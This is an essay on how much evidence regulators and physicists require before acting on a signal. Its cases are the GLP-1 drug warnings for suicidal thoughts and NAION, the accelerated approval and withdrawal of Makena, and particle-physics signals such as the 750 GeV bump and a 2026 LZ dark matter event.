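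This evidence is strong but incomplete. The Sentinel study counted self-harm that led to an insurance claim, so it missed most suicidal thoughts, and everyone in it had diabetes, whereas the warning was on drugs for weight loss. The main trials of semaglutide for obesity excluded people with recent major depression or a past suicide attempt, so they provide less evidence about the patients doctors would worry about most. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, kept a warning and has aligned its wording across the class, according to its *GLP-1 RAs and rare vision disorder*.

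### Sudden loss of vision

The second signal concerns non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which reduced blood flow damages the optic nerve. The patient suddenly and painlessly loses vision in one eye, sometimes permanently. Among people over 50, between 2.3 and 10.2 in 100,000 get it each year.

In July 2024 Hathaway and colleagues published a study of patients at a neuro-ophthalmology clinic in Boston. Among 710 patients with type 2 diabetes, 17 of the 194 prescribed semaglutide developed NAION, compared with 6 of the 516 on other diabetes drugs. Among 979 patients with overweight or obesity, 20 of the 361 prescribed semaglutide developed it, compared with 3 of the 618 on other drugs. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) gives the hazard ratios as 4.28 for the diabetes group and 7.64 for the overweight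 or obesity group.

These patients were at the clinic because a doctor already suspected something was wrong with their eyes or nerves. About 9% of the diabetic patients on semaglutide developed NAION within three years, roughly a hundred times the rate the FDA later found among people with diabetes who started GLP-1 drugs. The study justified further research, but it was a poor basis for estimating an ordinary user's risk.

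Denmark was well placed to check, because its national registers record nearly everyone's prescriptions and hospital diagnoses. Grauslund and colleagues followed 424,152 Danes with type 2 diabetes, and Simonsen and colleagues compared new users of semaglutide and SGLT-2 inhibitors in Denmark and Norway. Both found that semaglutide users had more than twice the rate of NAION. The Danish Medicines Agency received its first patient reports in the summer of 2024 and encouraged PRAC to start a separate review once the two studies were out (*PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*, 2025).

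In June 2025, PRAC concluded that the eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide (EMA, *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect*, 2025). It estimated that the drug roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, or about one additional case for every 10,000 people treated for a year. Patients who develop NAION should stop taking the drug. The EMA was the first regulator to conclude that there was a link, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk obesity drug linked to rare cause of sight loss*. Australia added a warning for all GLP-1 receptor agonists in July 2026 (Attwooll, *TGA issues GLP-1 RA class-wide safety update*, 2026).

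The FDA's analysis, which took until 9 November 2026, combined 126 randomised trials with 134,253 patients and identified only 15 probable cases of NAION. Ten were in people taking a GLP-1 drug and five in people taking a placebo, or 6.4 against 3.8 cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). If the drugs had no effect, at least ten of the fifteen cases would still fall in the larger GLP-1 group by chance about one time in four, so the difference is less than 1 sigma.

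The Sentinel data were more informative, though the answer depended on the comparison. The table sets the FDA's results beside the earlier studies.

| Study | People | Compared with | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hathaway, diabetes | 710 clinic patients | Other diabetes drugs | 4.28 (1.62–11.29) |
| Hathaway, overweight or obesity | 979 clinic patients | Other weight-loss drugs | 7.64 (2.21–26.36) |
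| Grauslund | 424,152 Danes with diabetes | No semaglutide | 2.19 (1.54–3.12) |
| Simonsen | About 61,000 Danes and Norwegians starting semaglutide, and a comparison group | SGLT-2 inhibitors | 2.81 (1.67–4.75) |
| FDA Sentinel | US adults with diabetes starting any GLP-1 drug | SGLT-2 inhibitors | 1.19 (0.91–1.54) |
| FDA Sentinel | US adults with diabetes starting any GLP-1 drug | DPP-4 inhibitors, another diabetes drug | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) |

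The estimated effect mostly shrank as the studies grew, but confidence that some effect exists probably increased. The first published estimate of a new effect is often too high because striking results are more likely to get noticed. The FDA's figures also cover every GLP-1 drug, so semaglutide's own ratio would be higher than the FDA's if it carries more of the risk than the others.

The FDA now requires a warning about NAION on every drug in the class. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) calls the risk "potential", and the agency's review of animal data found no mechanism. This looks like acceptance in L. Jonathan Cohen's sense, because the FDA uses the risk as a premise for labels and for advice to doctors without stating that the drugs cause NAION. A week later, The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026), a bulletin for prescribers, dropped the qualification. It called "the mechanism by which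 GLP-1 receptor agonists increase the risk" unclear, which assumes that they do increase it.

### What separated the two signals

The number of reports was not decisive. Regulators had far more reports of suicidal thoughts than the 28 reports of NAION that Denmark had received by the end of May 2025. A known mechanism was not decisive either. GLP-1 drugs act on parts of the brain that control appetite, so an effect on mood was at least as easy to imagine as one on the optic nerve. In both cases, the patients were already at higher risk, because depression is common among people with obesity, and diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea all make NAION more likely.

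The important difference between the two signals was whether the excess reappeared when researchers compared users with similar people not taking the drug. For suicidal thoughts, it did not appear in the trials or the health records. For NAION, it appeared in Boston, Scandinavia and one of the two American comparisons, and the few cases in the trials also tended to be among users. None of these results is conclusive, but the studies do not share all the same weaknesses. For example, unusual patients at one clinic cannot explain an excess in a national register.

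The two verdicts also differ in strength. The drugs could still raise the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior by an amount too small to detect, or only in people the trials excluded. The evidence for a NAION risk comes mostly from observational studies, in which doctors chose who got the drug instead of assigning it at random. An excess of one case in 10,000 person-years is small enough that unmeasured differences between patients could still account for part of it.

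### How much evidence is enough

The FDA required a warning about NAION on evidence that would not have justified taking the drugs off the market. Philosophers discuss such differences in how much evidence a decision needs in terms of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner, to whom Jeffrey was replying, illustrated the idea in 1953 by comparing the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand much more evidence for the first because a mistake would be much worse.

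Let p be the credence that a risk is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and H the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B). The numbers below are invented.

| Action | H | B | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the signal | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Add a warning | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Withdraw the drug | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A regulator with 30% credence that a safety signal is real should check the signal and add a warning but leave the drug on sale. The same credence can justify all three decisions. The EMA's guideline is consistent with this approach, since its criteria for setting priorities include how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen to patients who stopped.

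Certainty that a drug causes harm does not always justify withdrawing it, because the size of the risk matters too. In SELECT, a trial of 17,604 patients who had heart disease and overweight or obesity but not diabetes, 6.5% of those on semaglutide and 8.0% of those on placebo had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes over about three years. That is roughly 45 fewer events per 10,000 patients a year, against perhaps one additional case of NAION. For these patients, withdrawing the drug would do more harm than good even if it certainly causes NAION. In the formula, B would be negative, so no credence would be high enough to justify withdrawal.

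Jeffrey's reply, that scientists can leave such decisions to others, is less convincing for regulators, because they make the decisions. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the reply also overlooks the judgements that go into the evidence. Her main example was research on the toxicity of dioxins, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many tumours they showed. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes overstating the danger more likely and understating it less likely, so the choice depends partly on which error is worse.

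The same problem arises with the FDA's 15 "probable" cases of NAION. If the reviewers had excluded two of the ten cases in the GLP-1 group, the ratio of the two groups' rates would have fallen from about 1.7 to 1.3. Douglas's argument does not justify counting cases to get a preferred answer. The FDA can reduce the problem by setting the criteria in advance and having reviewers apply them without knowing who took the drug, but somebody still has to decide how strict the criteria should be.

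### The harm a false alarm does

An unnecessary warning can do harm. HMP Global Learning Network (2026) suggests that the suicide warning may have made patients anxious and reluctant to take the drugs, and led some people to blame the drugs for psychiatric symptoms they already had. Publicity about an unfounded worry also distorts the evidence by prompting more reports.

Even a warning about a real risk can do harm if people misjudge its size. In October 1995 British regulators warned that some contraceptive pills carried about twice the blood-clot risk of older ones. The risk was still only a few in 10,000, lower than in pregnancy. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the number of abortions in England and Wales rose by about 13,000 the following year. The regulators had good evidence for the doubling, but many patients heard only that the risk was twice as high.

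Regulators are also slow to remove warnings. Saxenda carried its suicide warning for about eleven years, and the FDA wanted data on more than two million people before removing it. By contrast, the agency added the NAION warning based on 15 trial cases and a set of observational studies. A single threshold can explain this difference. If a 10% credence that a drug poses a risk justifies a warning, regulators need only modest evidence to add one, but they must be more than 90% sure that there is no risk before removing it. The right threshold depends on how much harm an unnecessary warning does, which regulators rarely measure.

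## A drug approved on provisional evidence: Makena

Approvals can be as hard to remove as warnings. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker complete a larger trial to find out whether the drug helped babies. In 2019 that trial showed no benefit, but the drug stayed on sale for four more years.

### What each phase of testing justifies

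Drug companies usually test a drug in phases, each larger and more expensive than the last. Phase I trials measure the highest dose patients can tolerate. Phase II trials test whether the drug has enough effect to justify further development. Phase III trials compare it with the standard treatment on outcomes such as survival. A good result in an early phase justifies paying for the next one, but does not justify believing that the drug helps patients. Most phase II cancer trials, for example, have no comparison group, and success means that a tumour shrinks by at least half. Some drugs shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

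Simon's *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989) shows how to run a phase II trial so that as few patients as possible receive the drug if it is useless. Suppose doctors consider a drug useless if 10% of patients respond and worthwhile if 30% do. They treat 10 patients and stop if at most one responds. Otherwise they treat 19 more and drop the drug if five or fewer of all 29 respond.

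The chance that a useless drug stops after 10 patients is the chance of no responses plus the chance of exactly one:

0.9^10 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.349 + 0.387 = 0.736.

This matches Simon's 74%. On average, the trial of a useless drug needs only 10 + 0.264 × 19 ≈ 15 patients. The table shows how often each kind of drug reaches each outcome.

| Outcome | Useless drug (10% respond) | Worthwhile drug (30% respond) |
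|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 10 patients | 73.6% | 14.9% |
| Dropped after 29 patients | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| Goes on to further trials | 4.7% | 80.5% |

Passing this trial is still weak grounds for believing that a drug is worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter phase II, of which 50 are worthwhile and 950 are useless. About 40 of the worthwhile drugs and about 45 of the useless ones pass. A drug that has passed is therefore slightly more likely to be useless than worthwhile, though it deserves a larger trial much more than an untested drug does.

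Simon's rule allows a trial to stop early for failure but not for success. He reasoned that doctors have an ethical duty to stop giving patients an inactive drug, but often want to treat more patients with an active one to learn how well it works. Poor results in the first ten patients can end the work on a drug, but good results only lead to treating 19 more.

### Approval on a stand-in measure

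The FDA normally requires substantial evidence that a drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, or that it affects a measure already known to predict such a benefit. It has traditionally asked for two good trials. In 1992 it created a faster route, accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious conditions and offer an advantage over existing treatments. On this route, a company can win approval by showing an effect on a stand-in measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if that trial does not verify the benefit.

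According to the FDA drug centre's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), the evidence that a drug affects the stand-in is supposed to be as strong as the evidence for any other drug. The law tolerates uncertainty about whether the stand-in predicts what patients care about. Accelerated approval is therefore a kind of acceptance in L. Jonathan Cohen's sense. Doctors may prescribe on the premise that the drug helps, while the company must find out whether it does.

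### Two trials of Makena

Makena's active ingredient, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, is a synthetic hormone that the FDA first approved in 1956 for other uses. Between 1999 and 2002, researchers at 19 American university centres gave either the drug or a placebo to 463 women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely. In results published in 2003, 37% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, the usual definition of premature, compared with 55% of those on placebo.

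This looked like a large effect, but the placebo group did much worse than expected. The researchers had expected 37% of women on placebo to deliver preterm and designed the trial to detect a fall to 25%. About 37% of women on the drug delivered preterm, the rate expected without it. More than a quarter of the participants also came from a single centre in Alabama.

The trial was not designed to test whether the babies were healthier. In a later analysis that the FDA requested, 11.9% of babies in the drug group died or had a serious complication, compared with 17.2% in the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. In 2006 the agency's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for the health of newborns. Another worry was that if some early births happen because conditions in the womb have become harmful, delaying them could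 make things worse.

The FDA reconsidered Makena in 2010, after new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks have more problems than babies born at term. The research strengthened the case for using birth before 37 weeks as a stand-in for harm to babies, but the evidence that Makena prevents early births still came from one trial. The agency approved the drug in February 2011.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, had started in November 2009 and took nearly nine years. It randomized 1,708 women in nine countries, using almost the same entry criteria as the first trial. The table compares the two trials.

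| Outcome | First trial: drug | First trial: placebo | PROLONG: drug | PROLONG: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 310 | 153 | 1,130 | 578 |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Amag Pharmaceuticals, which then owned the drug, announced PROLONG's results in March 2019. The trial did not show a benefit to babies or reproduce the first trial's effect on the timing of birth. In the first trial, the estimated risk of birth before 37 weeks was 0.54 to 0.84 times as high with the drug as with placebo. In PROLONG, it was 0.88 to 1.28 times as high. These ranges do not overlap, so either the first result was partly a fluke or the women in the two trials differed in some way that affected the results.

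### How the provisional became settled

By 2019 American doctors had been relying on Makena for eight years. It had become the standard of care, according to *Current Approaches to Risk Assessment and Prevention of Preterm Birth*, a review published after PROLONG. Doctors had reasons to use it, since the first trial was randomised, the condition is serious, and there was no other approved drug. But a prescriber can't tell from the word "approved" how much remains uncertain.

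The approval also made it harder to run the trial meant to confirm it. Women who joined PROLONG had a one-in-three chance of receiving a placebo, when they could get the drug by prescription instead. More than half of the 391 American participants had enrolled before the February 2011 approval, in the trial's first fifteen months. The FDA had foreseen this difficulty and planned for an international trial, and the company recruited about 60% of the women in Russia and Ukraine. Critics later cited the trial's foreign population as a reason to discount its result.

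Amag paid $675 million for the drug in 2014 and took in more than $1 billion from it while the trial was running, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. These figures don't show that anyone deliberately slowed the trial. But a company in this position gains little by finishing quickly, because a good result only lets it keep selling the drug and a bad one may end sales.

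Insurers hardly reacted to the failed trial. Private health plans continued to cover Makena without restrictions, according to Citeline's *Makena’s Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure*. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) estimates that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, spent $362.3 million on the drug and its generic versions from 2019 to 2021. Doctors and patients partly responded. The company said in 2022 that use had fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published.

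### The arguments for keeping it

In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13 to 3 that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that the drug prevents premature birth. But they favoured withdrawal by only 9 votes to 7. A year later the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval. Covis Pharma, which took over Amag, asked for a hearing, and the FDA held one in October 2022.

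Covis argued that the drug might work only in women at high risk of premature birth, and that PROLONG might have missed the effect because it enrolled few of them. Premature birth was less than half as common in its placebo group as in the first trial's, and relatively few of its participants were Black or American. The drug centre replied that neither trial gave any sign that the drug worked only in high-risk women. In the first trial, Black women and other women had benefited about equally, so the smaller share of Black women in PROLONG could not explain why the benefit disappeared. PROLONG showed no effect among its American participants either.

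Covis then identified a subgroup of 87 high-risk women in PROLONG who seemed to benefit. According to the *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), Covis called the analysis "hypothesis generating", and the hearing officer agreed. Anyone who searches enough subgroups of a large trial will find one in which the drug looks good by chance. The finding might justify another trial, but it gave little support for continuing to sell the drug.

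Others argued that the drug was needed, because Black women in the United States have a much higher rate of premature birth than white women, and withdrawal would leave them without an approved treatment. Mark Klebanoff, who had worked on the first trial, and two colleagues had urged caution in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, because a minority at greatest risk appeared to benefit even if most women did not. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician on the advisory committee, answered that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". She conceded that no study could prove a drug had no effect, and thought the evidence was "basically back to square zero".

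The reasoning that justifies warnings on weak evidence supports Makena better than any subgroup analysis does. Even a small chance that a drug prevents premature births might justify taking it if its harms are rare enough. The drug centre replied that any risk is unacceptable without a demonstrated benefit. This seems hasty, because an undemonstrated benefit may still exist, and a patient with no alternative might reasonably gamble on it.

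But approving a drug also affects what can be learned about it. The drug centre argued that a new placebo-controlled trial was infeasible in the United States while Makena remained approved, and would take about ten years anyway. Covis claimed that keeping the approval would make recruitment easier. It cited a survey in which 78% of doctors and other providers said they were likely to recommend a placebo-controlled trial of an approved drug, but the question did not specify whether the drug was approved for the use under study. One adviser agreed with Covis, because patients might distrust a drug that the FDA had withdrawn. The experience of PROLONG supports the drug centre's argument. The committee's patient representative also supported it, saying that if the drug were on the market she would find a way to get it rather than risk being given a placebo.

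The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during another trial. In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw the drug but asked for time to let women finish their treatment. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, and Namandjé Bumpus, its chief scientist, refused and ended the approval on 6 April, as BioPharma Dive reports. They let the drug centre decide whether women already taking Makena could finish their treatment. The FDA had forced the removal of one use of the cancer drug Avastin in 2011, but according to Fortune (2023) it had never before forced a drug with an accelerated approval off the market.

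Withdrawing an approval does not have to end research on a drug. Covis had cited gefitinib, a lung cancer drug sold as Iressa, which the FDA left on the market after a failed confirmatory trial. Its maker withdrew it when further trials failed. Researchers later found that it helps patients whose tumours carry a particular genetic mutation, and the FDA approved it for them in 2015. If some group of women does benefit from Makena's ingredient, researchers could still identify them in a new trial. Meanwhile, pharmacies could still prepare the injection, and FDA (2024) proposed barring them from preparing it for this use.

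### Cancer drugs

Most accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 129 such approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. Of the 46 with more than five years of follow-up, 29 had become regular approvals, 10 had been withdrawn, and trial results were still pending for 7 after a median of 6.3 years.

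Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in only 20 of the 46 cases (43%), or about half if the seven unfinished trials are left out. Some shortfall is acceptable, since a programme that approved only drugs that later succeeded would keep good drugs from patients for years. More worryingly, at least nine of the 29 regular approvals must have come without such evidence. The FDA can convert a provisional approval to a regular one based on another stand-in measure, such as how long a tumour takes to start growing again, so a drug can lose its provisional label while it is still unknown whether it helps patients live longer or better.

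The FDA has become quicker to remove drugs that fail. Among cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, but the time to conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

The FDA sometimes extends a drug's provisional approval. In 2023 it refused full approval to sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, and gave its maker until February 2028 to complete another confirmatory trial. That will extend the provisional period to more than six years, according to Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Medicaid Evidence and Review of Cost Initiative (MERCI)*. A government audit described in Managed Healthcare Executive found that, across all diseases, 104 applications had unfinished confirmatory trials in 2022, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion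 date. One was for midodrine, a blood pressure drug that the FDA had provisionally approved in 1996.

### A deadline, a test and someone to end it

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, and by the approval date it must specify conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months. The law also replaced the old withdrawal hearing with a shorter procedure. It did not apply to Makena, because the proceedings had already begun.

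BioCentury's *Makena shows why FDA wants confirmatory trials started before accelerated approval* (2023) presents the drug as one of the cases that led to the reform. But Makena's confirmatory trial was already under way when the FDA approved the drug, and it did not finish until 2018. Requiring companies to start a trial before approval would not have prevented that delay, though requiring them to have enrolled most of the participants by then, at least in the country where the drug will be sold, might have.

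The confirmatory trial was the part of Makena's provisional approval that worked best. The FDA had specified it in the approval letter, and the trial's designers had chosen the outcomes in advance, including the babies' health. Even the company agreed that the results did not verify a benefit. The remaining dispute was over whether the trial had enrolled the right women and what should happen next.

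The deadline was weaker. The FDA originally expected the required studies by 2016 and 2018, but it later extended both dates by two years, and the drug remained approved in the meantime.

The FDA could also end the approval, but the law did not require it to, and the company could keep selling the drug while it contested the decision. The withdrawal came more than four years after the results were announced. Simon's design avoids this problem because the stopping rule is fixed before the first patient enrols and a drug goes no further unless enough patients respond, whereas a drug with accelerated approval stays on the market unless someone removes it.

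Congress could reverse this by making approvals expire automatically, but then slow trials would deprive some patients of drugs that work. The leukaemia drug ponatinib, for example, ran into safety concerns while its confirmatory trial was under way. The FDA kept it on the market with new safety measures, and the trial eventually verified its benefit. A less drastic option is to have manufacturers pay Medicaid higher rebates until their drugs win full approval. MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, has recommended this, according to Axios' *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022). Patients could still get the drug, and its maker would have a financial reason to finish the trial.

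## Unexplained signals in particle physics: the 750 GeV bump and the 2026 dark matter event

Doctors could not tell from the word "approved" how much remained uncertain about Makena. Particle physicists avoid this problem by grading their words. By convention, a team may call a 3 sigma signal evidence and a 5 sigma signal an observation, or discovery. A signal below 3 sigma is only an excess or a hint. The convention restricts announcements, but physicists are still free to work on hints, and theorists have written hundreds of papers about signals too weak to count as evidence.

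### Where the thresholds came from

In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld, a physicist at Berkeley, worried that his colleagues were finding too many new particles. They searched by plotting the combined masses of particles produced in collisions and looking for bumps. Rosenfeld estimated that they inspected so many plots a year that chance alone should produce hundreds of 3-sigma bumps and several 4-sigma ones. He advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma. He thought experimenters could publish a smaller bump but should treat it as a reason to repeat the experiment.

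In 1976 a team led by Leon Lederman at Fermilab, near Chicago, reported a cluster of electron-positron pairs with a combined mass near 6 GeV (1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton). The team calculated that chance would produce such a cluster about one time in fifty, and suggested calling the new particle the upsilon. The cluster disappeared with more data, and physicists renamed the supposed particle Oops-Leon. In 1977 the same team found a real particle at 9.5 GeV, which is now called the upsilon.

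The vocabulary settled in the 1990s. In 1994 one Fermilab team published "evidence" for the top quark at 2.8 sigma, and a year later two teams published its "observation" at 4.6 and 4.8 sigma. The thresholds were not yet strict. When two teams announced the Higgs boson in 2012, both had reached 5 sigma. Physicists use "evidence" even for things they fully expect to find. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (2026) uses the word in its title for a signal of solar neutrinos that agreed with predictions.

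### Looking in many places

Rosenfeld's worry now has a name, the look-elsewhere effect. A bump's local significance measures how surprising it is at the place where it appeared. Its global significance measures how surprising it would be to find a bump that large anywhere in the search. If a search covers N independent places, and p is the local p-value, the chance of at least one such bump is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

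Suppose a search covers 100 separate mass ranges. A 3-sigma bump has a p-value of 0.00135, so the chance of finding one somewhere is 1 − 0.99865^100, or 12.6%. That is only about 1.1 sigma. By the same calculation, a 5-sigma bump still amounts to about 4 sigma.

The correction depends on what counts as the search. It normally covers one analysis, but a large collaboration publishes many analyses a year, and nobody corrects for all of them.

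### One threshold for every claim?

Louis Lyons, a particle physicist at Oxford, reviewed the reasons for the 5-sigma rule in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (2013). Many 3-sigma and 4-sigma effects have disappeared. Researchers look in many places, and they may underestimate the errors in their apparatus. They also feel, often without saying so, that an unlikely claim needs more support. These reasons apply much more strongly to some claims than to others, so Lyons objected to using the same threshold for all of them. He proposed a range of thresholds, partly to provoke discussion. The table gives four of them.

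| Claim | Is it surprising? | Places to look | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | One | 3 |
| The Higgs boson | Moderately | Many masses | 5 |
| Dark matter striking a detector | Moderately | Several | 5 |
| Supersymmetry, in which every known particle has a partner | Yes | Very many | 7 |

Robert Cousins, a physicist at UCLA, has added that 5 sigma means different things in small and large data sets. With enough data, a 5-sigma deviation can be so small that "no effect" fits the data better than the rival theory does.

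The philosopher Kent Staley argued in 2017 that the threshold involves inductive risk, as a drug regulator's does, because physicists must weigh the harm of a mistaken announcement against that of a late one. His argument supports Lyons's sliding scale. The best argument for a single number is practical, because teams with a 4 sigma signal would find reasons to prefer a threshold of 4 if they could negotiate their own.

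### The 750 GeV bump

On 15 December 2015, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, presented the first results from the Large Hadron Collider at its new, higher energy. The teams run separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Both had found that collisions produced slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Accepted theory predicts no particle with that mass.

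ATLAS reported a local significance of 3.6 sigma and a global significance of 2.0 sigma, assuming a particle with a sharply defined mass. Chance would produce such a bump at that particular mass about once in 6,300 tries, but somewhere in the mass range searched about once in 44. CMS reported 2.6 sigma locally and 1.2 globally.

Neither result was impressive alone, but the two bumps caused excitement because they appeared at about the same mass. Once ATLAS had reported a bump at 750 GeV, someone checking the CMS data there was looking in only one place, so the local 2.6 sigma was arguably the relevant figure. A crude way to combine two independent results is to add their sigmas and divide by the square root of 2, which here gives (2.0 + 2.6) / 1.41, or about 3.3 sigma. That would be about enough to call the result evidence. But it overstates the significance, because the two teams were running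 many other searches, and a matching pair of bumps in any of them would have caused the same excitement.

Neither team claimed evidence. They reanalysed their data over the winter, and in March CMS, with a little more data, raised its local significance to 3.4 sigma and its global significance to 1.6 sigma. The collider was due to run again in 2016 anyway, so nobody had to decide whether the bump was worth new measurements.

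On 5 August 2016, at a conference in Chicago, both teams reported that the bump was gone. ATLAS had by then collected nearly four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a particle that caused the original 3.6 sigma excess should have produced an excess of about 7 sigma in the new data alone.

### Were 500 papers a waste?

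Theorists wrote roughly 500 papers about the bump in those eight months. In March 2016 one of these theorists, Mihailo Backović, published *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, a statistical model of such rushes to publish, which predicted no more than 310 papers about the bump by June. In April *Physical Review Letters*, the field's most prominent journal, published four of the proposed explanations with an editorial about them.

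The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that if theorists can quickly produce hundreds of publishable explanations for a fluctuation, their standards for a good explanation must be too weak. She has a point. When hundreds of incompatible models fit the same bump, the fit gives little reason to believe any of them.

It does not show that everyone should have ignored the bump. A particle that decays into two photons should usually decay in other ways too. One of the earliest papers, by Franceschini, Strumia and colleagues, worked out which other decays to expect, and experimenters could look for those in data they already had. In a 2020 analysis based on interviews with physicists, Sophie Ritson, who studies the history and philosophy of physics, found that they valued the bump for its potential to disrupt the accepted theory. One can judge a signal promising in this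 way while thinking it is unlikely to be real.

The 400th paper is harder to defend. Decisive data would arrive by the summer whatever theorists wrote, so a late paper could not speed up the verdict, and it could suggest few checks that others had missed. By Šešelja and Straßer's distinction, it was good for the field that somebody worked on the bump, but each additional theorist had less reason to. Citations probably encouraged too many papers, because the most popular ones received hundreds, which made it worthwhile to be early whether or not the particle existed. Still, the extra papers mainly took up theorists' time, and theorists had few other hints of new particles to work on in 2016.

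### One flash in a tank of xenon

Ten years later a weaker-looking signal started a similar rush. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) uses ten tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota to search for weakly interacting massive particles (WIMPs). WIMPs are a leading candidate for dark matter, the invisible substance that makes up about 85% of the mass in the universe and that astronomers know only through its gravity. On 1 September 2026 the collaboration announced that it could not easily explain one collision from 16 June 2023, according to Berkeley Lab (2026), which manages the detector.

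A particle that hits a xenon atom produces a flash of light and frees some electrons. These drift to the top of the tank, where they make a second flash. Radioactive decays mostly disturb an atom's electrons, causing what physicists call an electron recoil. A WIMP would instead strike the nucleus, causing a nuclear recoil, which frees fewer electrons for the same amount of light. The June 2023 event had far too few electrons for a typical electron recoil. If it was a nuclear recoil, its energy was about 248 keV, several times what physicists built such detectors to look for.

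The collaboration expected known backgrounds to produce 0.0106 events in the part of the data where this one lay, so the chance of seeing at least one there was about 1%. The full analysis also used the event's exact position and gave a local significance of 3.4 sigma. LZ had tested 616 hypotheses about dark matter, which reduce to 293 distinguishable predictions, and correcting for them lowered the global significance to 2.6 sigma. The correction raised the p-value from 0.00034 to 0.0047, a factor of only about 14, because many of the hypotheses predict nearly the same thing and one high-energy event favors all of those at once.

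Rick Gaitskell, the collaboration's spokesperson, said, "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter." The announcement, however, misread the p-value by describing 2.6 sigma as a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds could explain the event. Science News' *Dark matter hunters may have finally spotted a hint of the particles* gave 1 in 100, which is what 2.6 sigma comes to if one counts deviations in both directions. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the same day, in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?*, that an event can be unlikely to come from known backgrounds without being likely to be a WIMP.

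There are reasons for caution besides having only one event. The analysis was not blind, so the researchers could see the real data while deciding how to analyse them. They had tried an alternative called salting, in which someone adds fake events so that analysts cannot tell which are real, but it was unsuccessful, according to Scientific American's *Have we finally found dark matter?*. An earlier LZ search of the same 220 days of data, for gentler collisions, had found no dark matter but had turned up a background nobody had fully accounted for. *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (2025) reported that when xenon-124 decays in a rare way, unusually many of the freed electrons recombine with atoms. This leaves fewer electrons to detect, which makes the decay look more like a nuclear recoil. In 2020 the XENON1T collaboration, which ran a rival xenon detector, reported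 a possible sign of new particles that the detector's successor did not find.

### Explanations before publication

By 21 October at least 109 papers had discussed the event. Freese and Theodosopoulos's *Higgsino dark matter interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV nuclear-recoil event* proposed that it was a Higgsino, a hypothetical partner of the Higgs boson. *Physical Review Letters* published this proposal on 13 November and the LZ measurement itself, Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues' *Search for dark matter particle interactions* (2026), more than two weeks later, on 1 December.

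Any explanation has to account for the absence of weaker collisions. An ordinary heavy WIMP energetic enough to cause this event should also have caused dozens or hundreds of weaker ones that LZ would have seen. Kannike, Raidal and Strumia (2026), in *Boosted dark particles and the LZ nuclear recoil event*, therefore favour interactions that become stronger the harder the particle hits. Others, including Freese and Theodosopoulos, propose inelastic dark matter, which can scatter only if the collision has enough energy to lift the particle into a slightly heavier state, so the weaker collisions would not happen.

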